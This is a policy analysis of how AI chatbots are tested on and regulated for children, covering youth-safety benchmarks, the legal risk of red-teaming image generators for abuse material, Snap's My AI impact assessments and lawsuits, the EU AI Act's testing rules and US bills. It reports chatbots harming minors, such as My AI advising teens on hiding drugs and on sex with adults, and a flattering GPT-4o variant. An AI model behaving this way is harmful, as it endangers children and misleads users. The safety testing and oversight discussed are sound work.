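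CCDH's conversations lasted longer, but they do not show that two hours of talk weakened the safeguards. The testers worked through a list of requests, so a harmful reply after 72 minutes may only mean that the request came late on the list. They could have separated the two explanations by making the same request at the start of some conversations and at the end of others.

Longer simulations would help. In *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing*, the company apgard ai says it plans a benchmark that follows the course of a conversation. With enough computing power, a language model could play a lonely teenager for the equivalent of six months, and researchers could see whether the chatbot begins to discourage other friendships. But the simulated teenager would not lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so measuring dependence requires real people, as in the study by OpenAI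 and MIT.

A full assessment by Common Sense Media can take weeks, and Torney concedes that the product may have changed by the time the group publishes. Automated tests are quicker, but many call the model through an API and so leave out the age checks, memory and crisis messages that a teenager using the product would encounter.

### Ethical review and the people who read the replies

A simulated child is not a human subject, so the Common Rule does not require a review board to examine these tests, even when the federal government funds them. That seems right in most cases. Lying about a tester's age harms no real child and reveals how the company treats people who give that age, though the company might object to the lie.

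It is harder to say whether the graders are human subjects. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues asked 30 parents to judge, as parents and without a written policy, whether each answer was acceptable. They also measured how often two parents agreed (78% of the time). A study of what parents find acceptable collects information about the parents, so they could count as human subjects if the Common Rule applied, though a board would probably find such a survey of adults exempt. People hired only to apply a company's scoring guide look more like employees.

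Both groups may have to read distressing material. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that harmful content and habitually thinking like an attacker can harm red teamers psychologically. A tester who plays a suicidal girl for two hours also has to keep asking for the replies that are hardest to read. CCDH put a content warning and helpline numbers at the front of its report, even though its readers see only extracts.

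Krishna-Kumar and colleagues state that the research took place with informed consent, and that researchers knew the categories of content in advance and could opt out at any time. The ethics statement for KIDBench covers children's privacy and the misuse of its prompts, but does not mention the people who rated them. An opt-out protects a salaried researcher better than a freelancer who is paid per answer and may lose income by refusing. Employers could also limit the hours testers spend on the worst material and provide counselling that testers can use without telling a manager.

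Language models can do much of the grading, which is probably the best argument for using them, but people still have to check their work. CAREBench needed 1,021 human labels to check its model judges, and someone also has to read the cases the judges might have gotten wrong.

Publishing a benchmark creates another risk, of the long-range kind that review boards may not consider. Some of CAREBench's prompts and the answers they received could help an adult manipulate a child. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues released 500 prompts from a larger collection and kept the rest private, mainly so they can later check whether developers have trained their models to pass the public ones.

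### When the test itself may be a crime

All four benchmarks use text, and CAREBench deliberately leaves out requests for child sexual abuse material. Criminal law is an obstacle to testing image generators with such requests, because a tester who makes one to check the safeguards may commit an offence if the safeguards fail.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, or an image that looks like such a photograph, including on a computer. A person charged with possessing or distributing such images can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but that defence does not cover making them. The Act has a separate exception for work necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a developer testing its own product before release could not be confident that a court would apply it.

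In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to remove the risk of prosecution for approved organisations. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography, or intimate images made without consent. Testers are protected from prosecution only once the provision is in force and they hold an authorisation.

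The government also promised to bring together a group of experts to help design safeguards. They were to consider how to keep illegal images from leaking and how to support the researchers' wellbeing. American research rules have no equivalent provision for the wellbeing of people who test a model.

The scheme as announced permits testing but does not require it. The children's charity NSPCC argued that it should be compulsory for developers. That argument is persuasive because the companies least likely to volunteer may be the ones with the weakest safeguards. But a duty to test would lead more people to produce and view child sexual abuse images, so it would need strict limits on who does the testing. The same bill proposed a new offence of possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to generate such images, aimed at people who build these tools on purpose.

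American federal law also covers computer-generated images. The definition of child pornography includes an image indistinguishable from one of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A separate statute covers obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including drawings, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists. The Constitution limits these laws. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban that covered virtual images even if they were neither obscene nor made with real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images but let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

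Testers can take little reassurance from these rulings, because the test is meant to produce the image and nobody can know beforehand whether it will be obscene or look like a real child. Congress provided a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it suits a person who comes across an image by accident, not a team that deliberately tests a model many times. Online providers must also report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find on their services, so a developer whose test produced such material might have to report its own result.

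Prosecutors might well decline to charge a researcher who acted in good faith, but a university or small charity could reasonably refuse to rely on that. The legal risk falls on outside testers as well as developers, and outsiders are best placed to contradict a company that calls its image generator safe. A British authorisation would not help them in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

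## Snapchat's My AI: privacy law as a check before release

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began considering an AI chatbot in January 2023 and released one, My AI, the next month. It runs on OpenAI's GPT models, and Snap presents it to users as a friend. British law required Snap to assess the risks to users before releasing it. The dispute over whether Snap did this properly shows how far privacy law can substitute for a review board.

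### A trial on subscribers, many of them teenagers

On 27 February 2023, Snap released My AI to subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid service. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, later investigated the launch. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its most engaged users respond. The release was therefore a test that could show whether people liked My AI, but without a control group it could not show how the chatbot affected them.

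Snap first tried My AI on paying Snapchat+ subscribers, a group with an unusually large share of teenagers. About 25.5% of Snapchat+'s daily British users in March 2023 were aged 13 to 17, as were about 35.5% of the people who used My AI on an average day before the wider release. The only comparable figure for Snapchat as a whole, from May 2024, is about 14.5%.

On 14 March, The Washington Post published columnist Geoffrey Fowler's tests of My AI, which real teenagers were already using. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) describes the tests in a lawsuit against Snap. My AI told a user whose account listed an age of 15 how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. When the listed age was 13, it suggested candles or music to set the mood for sex with an adult. West Virginia has also sued, and in its complaint the user says she is 12 and the man is 31, according to Bot Mutiny's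 *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026).

Snap released My AI to all its users on 19 April, five weeks after the article. Utah alleges that the company had tested it for an unusually short time. The state also alleges that senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless" because it hadn't been tested enough, according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they resemble the warnings that OpenAI overruled two years later.

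### What the law required beforehand

Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. New technology makes this more likely. The assessment must contain:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why;
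- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures the company plans to take against those risks.

If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the company must consult the regulator before it starts.

The law covers more than leaks and misuse of data. The ICO interprets "rights and freedoms" as including the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and expects companies to consider any harm their use of data may cause. This can include harm from a chatbot's reply to a teenager, because the company produces the reply by processing what the teenager wrote.

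Britain's children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The first makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in designing a service. Others require an impact assessment that accounts for children's different ages and needs, and prohibit companies from using children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account, though breaking it is not an offence in itself.

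If the fifteen-year-old in the imagined A/B test lived in Leeds, the company would need an assessment for its chatbot. It might not need a new one for the test, since replies that end with a question use the same data as replies that don't. The regulator could object that more questions lead a lonely girl to reveal more about herself, and that keeping her talking is not obviously in her best interests. Either way, the duty depends on how the company uses data, and an experiment can change a child's experience a great deal with little change in how the company uses her data.

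### Five assessments in nine months

Snap finished its first assessment on 24 February 2023, three days before the launch to subscribers. It produced a second on 13 April, just before the general release, and two more in May. All four covered risk in a brief table of one-word ratings, without reasons. They rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable", its severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". But the regulator provisionally found that neither of the first two assessments listed any extra protection for teenagers, although Snap wrote the second a month after the Post's tests.

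In the four assessments, Snap also rated the risk to teenagers as still "high" after its safeguards, and marked it as "accepted". On its face, the high remaining risk meant that Snap had to consult the regulator before launching. Snap had asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the regulator then asked to see the assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and was "not minded to share it at this stage". The regulator formally demanded it in May and opened an investigation in June.

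On 6 October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary notice, which set out provisional findings and gave Snap a chance to respond. The regulator proposed ordering Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI until the company produced an adequate assessment. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, the first full month of the general rollout, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

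One of the provisional findings concerned a safeguard that Snap had removed. Snap's early assessments relied on a notice telling new users of My AI not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later took that instruction out of the notice and left it on a support page, even though users were sharing sensitive information. Snap did not explain the change in the assessment.

Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November. In it, Snap explained step by step what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplies advertisements for My AI's replies. Snap also gave user numbers, discussed seven general risks, and explained why it had rejected some alternative safeguards. In a separate part, it considered teenagers under each of the code's 15 standards. The table shows three of the ratings from that part.

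| Risk to users aged 13–17 | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Not understanding how My AI uses their data, or its limitations | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling that leads to harmful recommendations or advertisements | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

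The safeguards included telling OpenAI's model whether a user was under 18, so that its answers could suit the user's age. Snap used the lower of the user's stated age and the age Snap had inferred. It also provided a notice written for teenagers, let parents see whether their child was using My AI, and tried to make the chatbot less useful for cheating on homework. Snap later let parents switch My AI off.

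The regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order. It found that Snap's assessment complied with the law "as of 22 November 2023", nearly nine months after the launch. It also accepted that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. A senior executive had said in a signed witness statement that the team judged the remaining risk to teenagers to be "medium" in February, but recorded it wrongly and copied the mistake into the next three versions without noticing.

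The regulator remarked on how such an important error could survive four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". Even on Snap's account, nobody at the company had read the conclusion about children closely enough to see that it was wrong. The ICO told the industry in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. But Snap had been able to keep My AI running while it improved the paperwork.

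### Where an impact assessment falls short of ethical review

In its fifth assessment, Snap considered psychological harm and recognised that teenagers might rely on My AI too much for emotional support, which could leave them isolated or lonely. The law did not require evidence, so Snap could meet its duty by reasoning about the risk. OpenAI and MIT, by contrast, asked people how lonely they were before and after a month with a chatbot.

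The regulator judged whether Snap had considered each subject, but often declined to say whether Snap's conclusions were right. For example, it took no view on whether Snap was reasonable to argue that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" about sharing information with My AI than with a traditional search service. The High Court has held in another case that a company must use "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry". This standard rules out a careless or plainly false assessment, but a company can still meet it with an optimistic one.

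In Utah's tests, My AI kept chatting with a user who claimed to be 12 and then 8, and it suggested a sexual remark that a 15-year-old could make to her teacher. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection did not date most of these conversations, but it described the problem as continuing in June 2025, long after Snap had told the British regulator that My AI took users' ages into account. The American product may have differed from the British one, but a company can still list a safeguard in a satisfactory assessment without showing that it works.

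Snap also did not have to ask teenagers or their parents whether they would take part in a trial. It named consent, its contract with users and its own legitimate interests as legal grounds for using their data, and the regulator did not examine whether those grounds were valid. In Britain a 13-year-old can consent to an online service's use of personal data without a parent's approval. For a time Snap's notice described My AI's technology as "experimental", but it did not ask users to join an experiment.

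Privacy law also doesn't require outside approval unless the company rates its own remaining risk as high, which gives the company a reason to rate it "medium". If Subpart D had covered the trial on subscribers, a review board would have judged the risk itself. Given the words "probable" and "significant" in the first assessment, the board could hardly have found the risk minimal without good evidence for the safeguards. California's Adam's Law, by contrast, includes a risk assessment that is not limited to the use of data.

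### The complaint nobody has seen

In the United States, the FTC announced on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The investigation began as a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) refers to "risks and harms to young users" and says the agency had reason to believe that Snap was violating the law or about to, but gives no details. The complaint is not public, as the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) noted. Snap replied that My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes" and that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

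The commission's three Democrats voted for the referral four days before President Trump took office, with the two Republicans absent. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Outsiders can't properly weigh that objection without seeing the complaint, but it points to a real difficulty for any American case based on what a chatbot tells a child, because a company can argue that the answers are protected speech. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman that month, and the Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint by early December 2026.

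States have gone further, with Utah suing Snap in June 2025 and West Virginia in November 2026. In its complaint, West Virginia specifically criticises the early release to subscribers, who it says included thousands of teenagers, and quotes Snap's description of it as a way to "test new features at scale", Bot Mutiny reports. Both states mainly accuse Snap of misleading families about safety. On that theory, a company that warned families about an untested chatbot would be harder to sue, even if it exposed just as many children. In a letter to AI companies, a coalition of attorneys general objected more directly to the use of children "as guinea pigs", according to the West Virginia Attorney General.

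### American privacy law and A/B tests

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the American law on parental consent for data from children under 13, and it also applies to AI tutors in schools. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) called the My AI complaint a potential child privacy case, but the FTC's statement cites only the FTC Act. COPPA would not protect the teenagers in Snap's trial, because Snapchat's minimum age is 13, but the British code protects them until they turn 18.

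For younger children, COPPA applies if a service is directed at them or if the company actually knows it is collecting a child's information. It is unclear whether Snap "knows" this when a user tells only the chatbot that she is eight. If that does not count as knowledge, a company could benefit from building a chatbot that ignores what children say about their age.

The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The revised rule requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In explaining the rule, the FTC said that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral. If Snap offered My AI to ten-year-olds, a parent's general consent could cover sending a child's question to OpenAI for an answer, but Snap would need separate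 consent to let OpenAI train new models on it. If Snap trained its own model on the question, only the general consent would apply, because Snap would not be disclosing the data.

The rule also has an exception for "internal operations". A service may collect an identifier, such as a cookie or device number, without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only for certain purposes, including analysing how the service functions and personalising content. The definition does not mention A/B testing, but when the FTC revised it in 2013, the agency said it covered optimisation and statistical reporting, so comparing two layouts of a children's game would probably qualify. In 2024 the FTC proposed barring companies from using the exception to prompt children to spend more time on a service, but it left this out of the final rule.

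A chatbot would seldom fit the exception, because children's messages often contain names and other personal details, so the company would need a parent's consent to offer it at all. COPPA would not then require the company to ask again before giving half the children a more persistent version, unless the test materially changed how it collected, used or disclosed their data. Like the British assessment, COPPA deals much more with how a company handles children's data than with how the chatbot affects them.

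### Asking the companies how they test

In September 2025 the FTC, by then under Ferguson, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children. The agency asked how the companies measure, test and monitor their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). It also asked how they evaluate safety when a chatbot acts as a companion, and how they limit its use by children and teenagers.

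Complete answers to the FTC's orders could reveal whether the companies run A/B tests on minors and which harms they count. OpenAI has made neither clear in its public statements about teenagers. But as Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, the orders gather information for a study and do not themselves accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. Its last comparable study, of social media and video streaming companies, began with orders in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

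## The EU AI Act's rules for testing on people in real conditions

British privacy law applied to Snap's trial of My AI only because of the data Snap used. The European Union's AI Act regulates some product tests directly. Before a company tests certain high-risk AI systems on people, it must write a plan, get an authority's approval and obtain each person's consent, regardless of who funds the test. The Act does not treat most chatbots as high-risk, so these rules do not cover them.

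### Which systems the testing rules cover

Articles 60 and 61 cover "testing in real world conditions", meaning a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check whether a system complies with the Act. The company that develops the system, called the provider, can run such a trial at any time before release. If the trial meets all the conditions, it does not count as a release, so the provider can test the system on people before the system meets the full requirements for a high-risk product.

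An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which in education are deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits someone, and watching for cheating in tests. AI in a product such as a medical device or a toy is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product needs an outside assessment. Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, extended it to medical devices, toys and several other kinds of product. A talking toy such as Gabbo would still rarely be covered, because most toy manufacturers may assess their own products.

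The Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 60 would therefore not cover a university team that built an exam grader only for a study, but it would cover a company preparing to sell one. Rules in the United States do roughly the reverse, covering the university team but not the company.

### An exam grader tried on fifteen-year-olds

Suppose a company has built a system that grades history essays and wants to try it on 300 fifteen-year-olds at five schools in the EU before selling it. The essays count towards the pupils' final grades. The European Commission gives this kind of grading as an example of a use that Annex III covers.

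The company writes a testing plan that describes the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products under the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. Silence from an American review board never counts as approval. A board that regularly reviews research on children must also consider including someone experienced in working with them, while Article 60 does not require the authority to have such expertise. However, the authority is a public body with no stake in the trial, whereas a university's board reviews its own colleagues' work. The authority can also inspect the trial without warning.

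The company must then register the trial in an EU database. According to Springlex's *Annex IX*, the entry includes a trial number, a description of the system, and contact details for the company and the organisations using the system, in this case the schools.

The company must obtain informed consent before the trial starts. Article 61 requires clear information about the trial's aims and length, the right to refuse or leave, how to have the system's decisions reversed, and whom to contact. The company must date and document the consent and give a copy to the pupil or a legal representative. The only harm the article mentions is the "possible inconvenience" of taking part, whereas the Common Rule requires researchers to describe foreseeable risks and discomforts. But a company could not safely omit the risks, because the Act's definition of informed consent requires telling participants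 everything relevant to their decision to take part.

In some ways these terms are stricter than the American ones. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, so the company cannot ask for a waiver because getting consent is impracticable. There is also no exemption for normal educational practices, which in the United States would probably cover the same trial even with federal funding. European pupils can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data immediately, while the Common Rule lets people leave but gives them no general right to deletion.

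It is hard to ensure that consent is "freely given" in a classroom, because the teacher who hands out the forms also gives the grades. If three pupils in a class of 28 refuse, somebody has to grade their essays in the usual way, preferably without mentioning the extra work, which could pressure them to consent.

People must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions effectively. The simplest arrangement is for a teacher to grade every essay and for only that grade to count. If the machine's grade counted until someone complained, a pupil could lose a place on a course before anyone corrected a wrong grade. Subpart D has no equivalent rule, though a review board could impose one on its own initiative under its general duty to keep risks low.

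The trial can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs the extra time. The Common Rule sets no maximum length, though boards generally review riskier studies at least once a year.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the authority. It must also reduce the danger immediately or suspend the trial until it has done so. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A grader that consistently marked down pupils with dyslexia might count as such a breach. One that humiliated a boy with a scathing comment probably would not, although under the Common Rule this could be an "unanticipated problem" that the researchers must report to their board. Under the Act, the company is also liable for damage during the trial under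 ordinary liability law.

### What the Act leaves out for children

Article 60's only condition specifically for children is that people who belong to vulnerable groups because of their age or disability must be "appropriately protected". The Act does not define this phrase, so the company proposes the protections and the authority decides whether they are enough. An authority could refuse a dangerous trial for not protecting children appropriately, but it has no fixed standard to apply, such as the four risk categories in Subpart D.

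The Act also has no separate rule on assent. It defines consent as the subject's own expression of willingness, which suggests that the fifteen-year-olds must agree themselves. But it refers to a legal representative "as appropriate". It doesn't specify at what age a parent must consent, or what happens if the parent agrees and the child refuses. Under Subpart D, the child's refusal would normally prevail.

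Other laws fill part of this gap. Article 60 leaves in place any ethical review that EU or national law already requires. If the product is a medical device, such as a chatbot meant to treat teenage depression, the EU's device regulation normally requires an ethics committee's review and a legal representative's consent before a clinical investigation on minors. The child must take part in the consent process in a way suited to their age, and a child who can weigh the information can refuse. The investigation must also offer the child a direct benefit that outweighs the risks. EU law on drug trials is similar, but it also allows research that benefits children as a group if the risk and burden are minimal. Together these rules come close to Subpart D and would cover a trial like Therabot's if it were run on teenagers.

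They do not cover the exam grader, but national law might. Sweden's ethical review act lets people aged 15 to 17 consent for themselves if they understand what the research involves, and requires guardians to consent for younger children. But it applies only to some research, such as studies that use sensitive personal data or try to affect people physically or psychologically, and grading history essays may do neither. Denmark's requirement for ethics committee review mainly covers health research. So in much of the EU, the protection of the 300 pupils may depend on how the authority interprets "appropriately protected".

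### A companion chatbot and the same pupils

Suppose another company wants to test a new companion chatbot on the same 300 pupils for two months. Companionship is not one of the uses in Annex III, and the chatbot is neither a medical device nor a toy, so Articles 60 and 61 do not apply and the company does not need the testing plan, approval or consent they require. It must still tell the pupils they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and data protection law may require an assessment.

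The Act classifies AI systems by risk, whereas Subpart D classifies studies by risk. A trial of a high-risk AI grading system can be almost harmless if the teacher's grade is the one that counts, while a trial of a chatbot that the Act doesn't class as high-risk could harm a lonely girl. Some of the safeguards would also work poorly for the chatbot, because nobody can take back a reply the girl has already read, whereas a teacher can change a grade.

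Small changes to the product could bring it under the rules. The Commission's examples of high-risk education systems include a personalised learning assistant, so a chatbot that evaluated pupils' answers to decide what they should study next might be covered. Emotion recognition is also high-risk, but only when it uses biometric data such as a voice or face, so inferring sadness from a pupil's typed messages would not count. In schools, the Act bans biometric emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons.

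Article 60 covers testing only before release, so it would normally not cover an A/B test of an update to a chatbot that people already use, like OpenAI's in April 2025. But a company can't get around the Act by releasing a product as an experiment. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that calling a product "beta" doesn't determine whether it is on the market, because even supplying it for free can count as putting it there.

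The chatbot company could apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI under an agreed plan. Sandboxes are also open to systems that are not high-risk, but joining is voluntary, and a company that expects difficult questions about lonely teenagers has little reason to apply.

### Two rules that protect children without governing tests

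Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers both the release and the use of any AI system, whether high-risk or not.

A chatbot that exploited a fifteen-year-old's inexperience to keep her talking all night, until she stopped going to school, might well break this rule. A regulator would have more trouble proving significant harm in the imagined A/B test, because the company collected no evidence of it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives companies a reason to avoid obvious exploitation, but nobody has to check a test against Article 5 before it begins.

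The Omnibus added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made to generate it and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly do so because they lack adequate safeguards. Under the amendment's preamble, red teaming to check compliance is acceptable only where national law gives testers a defence. Testers in the EU therefore face much the same legal uncertainty as those in Britain and the United States.

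Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a product's life. As part of this, they must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The company with the exam grader might compare its grades for pupils who have dyslexia, or who are still learning the language, with the grades experienced teachers give the same work. Article 9 does not require the company to involve pupils in this work, and does not apply to the companion chatbot.

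### What applies in December 2026

Article 60 became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The Omnibus postponed most requirements for high-risk systems themselves.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Testing and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
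| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for Annex III systems, including Article 9 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Because of this order, the law for now makes it easier to release an exam grader than to test it. In December 2026, a company that wants to test a grader before release needs a plan, approval and consent, while a company that sells one to schools does not yet have to meet the main requirements for high-risk systems. A grader already on the market before December 2027 can remain exempt from those requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities, which probably include state schools, must comply by August 2030.

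No court appears to have settled whether Article 60 has any effect yet. A company might argue that it doesn't, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. That argument seems weak, since Article 60 refers directly to the uses listed in Annex III.

No registered test of this kind appears to have become public by early December 2026. Some may exist, because the European Commission's *Article 71* notes that parts of the database on real-world testing are not open to the public. The database may also not be ready. A report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* found that registration of high-risk systems had apparently been delayed to the second half of 2027, although the Omnibus had not moved the duty to register. If registration of tests has been delayed too, it is unclear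 how a company could comply with Article 61, which requires it to give each participant the test's registration number.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only delayed the rules and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* objects to treating every use of AI in assessment alike. The Act already exempts certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is software that sorts applications and flags duplicates without deciding who gets a place.

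More seriously, the consent rule could bias the sample, a risk the researchers who tested Medly raised about signed forms. If pupils who struggle at school are less likely to return the form, a company could test its grader mostly on confident writers and miss the errors that matter most. Article 61 requires consent beforehand, so the company could not let parents opt out instead. For a trial in which only the teacher's grade counts, an American board's power to waive consent seems more sensible.

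Civil society groups make the opposite complaint, that the delays weaken protection where the risks are highest. The EU replies that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This reply has some merit, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts only one published standard for high-risk systems. Missing standards are a reason to delay detailed technical requirements, but a poor reason to delay a duty as simple as considering whether a product could harm children.

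*Testbed Europe* objects to the idea behind the testing rules, describing the Act as an infrastructure for continuous experimentation that determines, among other things, "who bears technological uncertainty". In the grading trial, the pupils bear some of that uncertainty while the company gains a better product. But the pupils would bear more if their school bought an untested grader, and they can refuse to take part in a trial. The objection is stronger for the companion chatbot, because the pupils who try it bear the same uncertainty but have no right under Article 61 to be asked first.

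## Two bills in the US Congress: review boards for experiments, or a ban on product research on minors

Two bills in the US Congress would regulate the experiments that online platforms run on their users, whereas the EU's testing rules depend on the kind of AI system being tested. The DETOUR Act would require the largest companies to get users' consent and a review board's approval for these experiments. The SPY Kids Act would ban most product research on users under 17. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

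### Consent and a review board

Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2019. Part of the bill covers manipulative design, such as screens that trick people into handing over data, and the rest covers experiments.

Under the 2019 text, a "large online operator" may not divide users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. Accepting general terms of service does not count as consent, which would have defeated Facebook's claim that users had consented to its emotion experiment. At least every 90 days, the company must tell users about any experiments on them meant to increase engagement or sales, and tell the public which such experiments it is running or has finished. It must also set up a review board that can approve, change or reject all behavioural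 research on its users.

The company would choose the board, as Facebook did for its voluntary panel. But it would have to register the board with the FTC and disclose the members' names, pay and conflicts of interest, and how the board reports to management. The FTC would write rules to keep the board independent. The bill does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it has nothing like Subpart D's categories for children.

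A company counts as large if it has more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. OpenAI would very probably qualify because of ChatGPT. The maker of a companion chatbot with two million lonely users would not, however risky its experiments were. Koko was also too small. The bill would not have covered the Zurich experiment either, because outsiders ran it on Reddit's users without Reddit's involvement.

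### How the DETOUR Act changed

Warner and Fischer introduced the bill again in 2021 and 2023, joined by Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The table compares the three versions.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments covered | Any study of users' behaviour | Any study of users' behaviour | Only those designed to alter users' emotions |
| Users whose consent does not count | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 17 |
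| If the company finds that consent was missing | No specific duty | Get consent within two business days, or delete the data | Get consent within two business days, or delete the data |
| Right to opt out later | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Who writes guidance on design | An industry body registered with the FTC | An industry body registered with the FTC | The company's review board, using research by a federal standards institute |

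Read literally, the early definition covered even a test of whether people click a green button more often than a blue one, so a company would have needed consent from every user in the test. The U.S. Senate's 2023 version covers only research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users".

That narrower definition fits the Facebook experiment well, but it probably excludes OpenAI's test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI was trying to make better use of feedback, and nothing suggests that it intended to change how people felt. The definition spares companies a lot of pointless paperwork, but it misses experiments with unplanned emotional effects.

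The change in age has a larger effect on teenagers. Under the U.S. Senate's 2021 version of the DETOUR Act, a sixteen-year-old could agree to an experiment without a parent. In the latest version, from 2023, her consent does not count, and the bill has no provision for a parent to consent in her place. Although the bill provides for review boards, taken literally it bans large companies from running emotional experiments on anyone under 17, even if the study is careful and the family is willing. A university could seek approval under Subpart D to test whether a gentler chatbot helps grieving teenagers, but OpenAI could not run the same study.

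### A ban with a safety exception

Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks sponsored the Stop Profiling Youth and Kids Act (SPY Kids Act) as a separate bill, and House leaders later made it part of the much larger Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act). The House passed the package by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

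The text in the Congressional Record (2026) bars covered platforms from "market or product-focused research" on any user or visitor they know is under 17. It exempts research necessary to comply with federal or state law and research "used solely to improve the privacy, security, transparency, or safety" of the platform. The bill does not define market or product-focused research, but an A/B test of a feature almost certainly counts.

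The word "solely" limits what a company may do with the results. Suppose a social network tests two midnight reminders on fifteen-year-olds to see which gets more of them to log off. It may use the results to pick the better reminder, but it breaks the rule if it also passes the data to the team that chooses notifications to bring teenagers back in the morning. The condition is strict, but a regulator would need the company's internal records to prove a violation.

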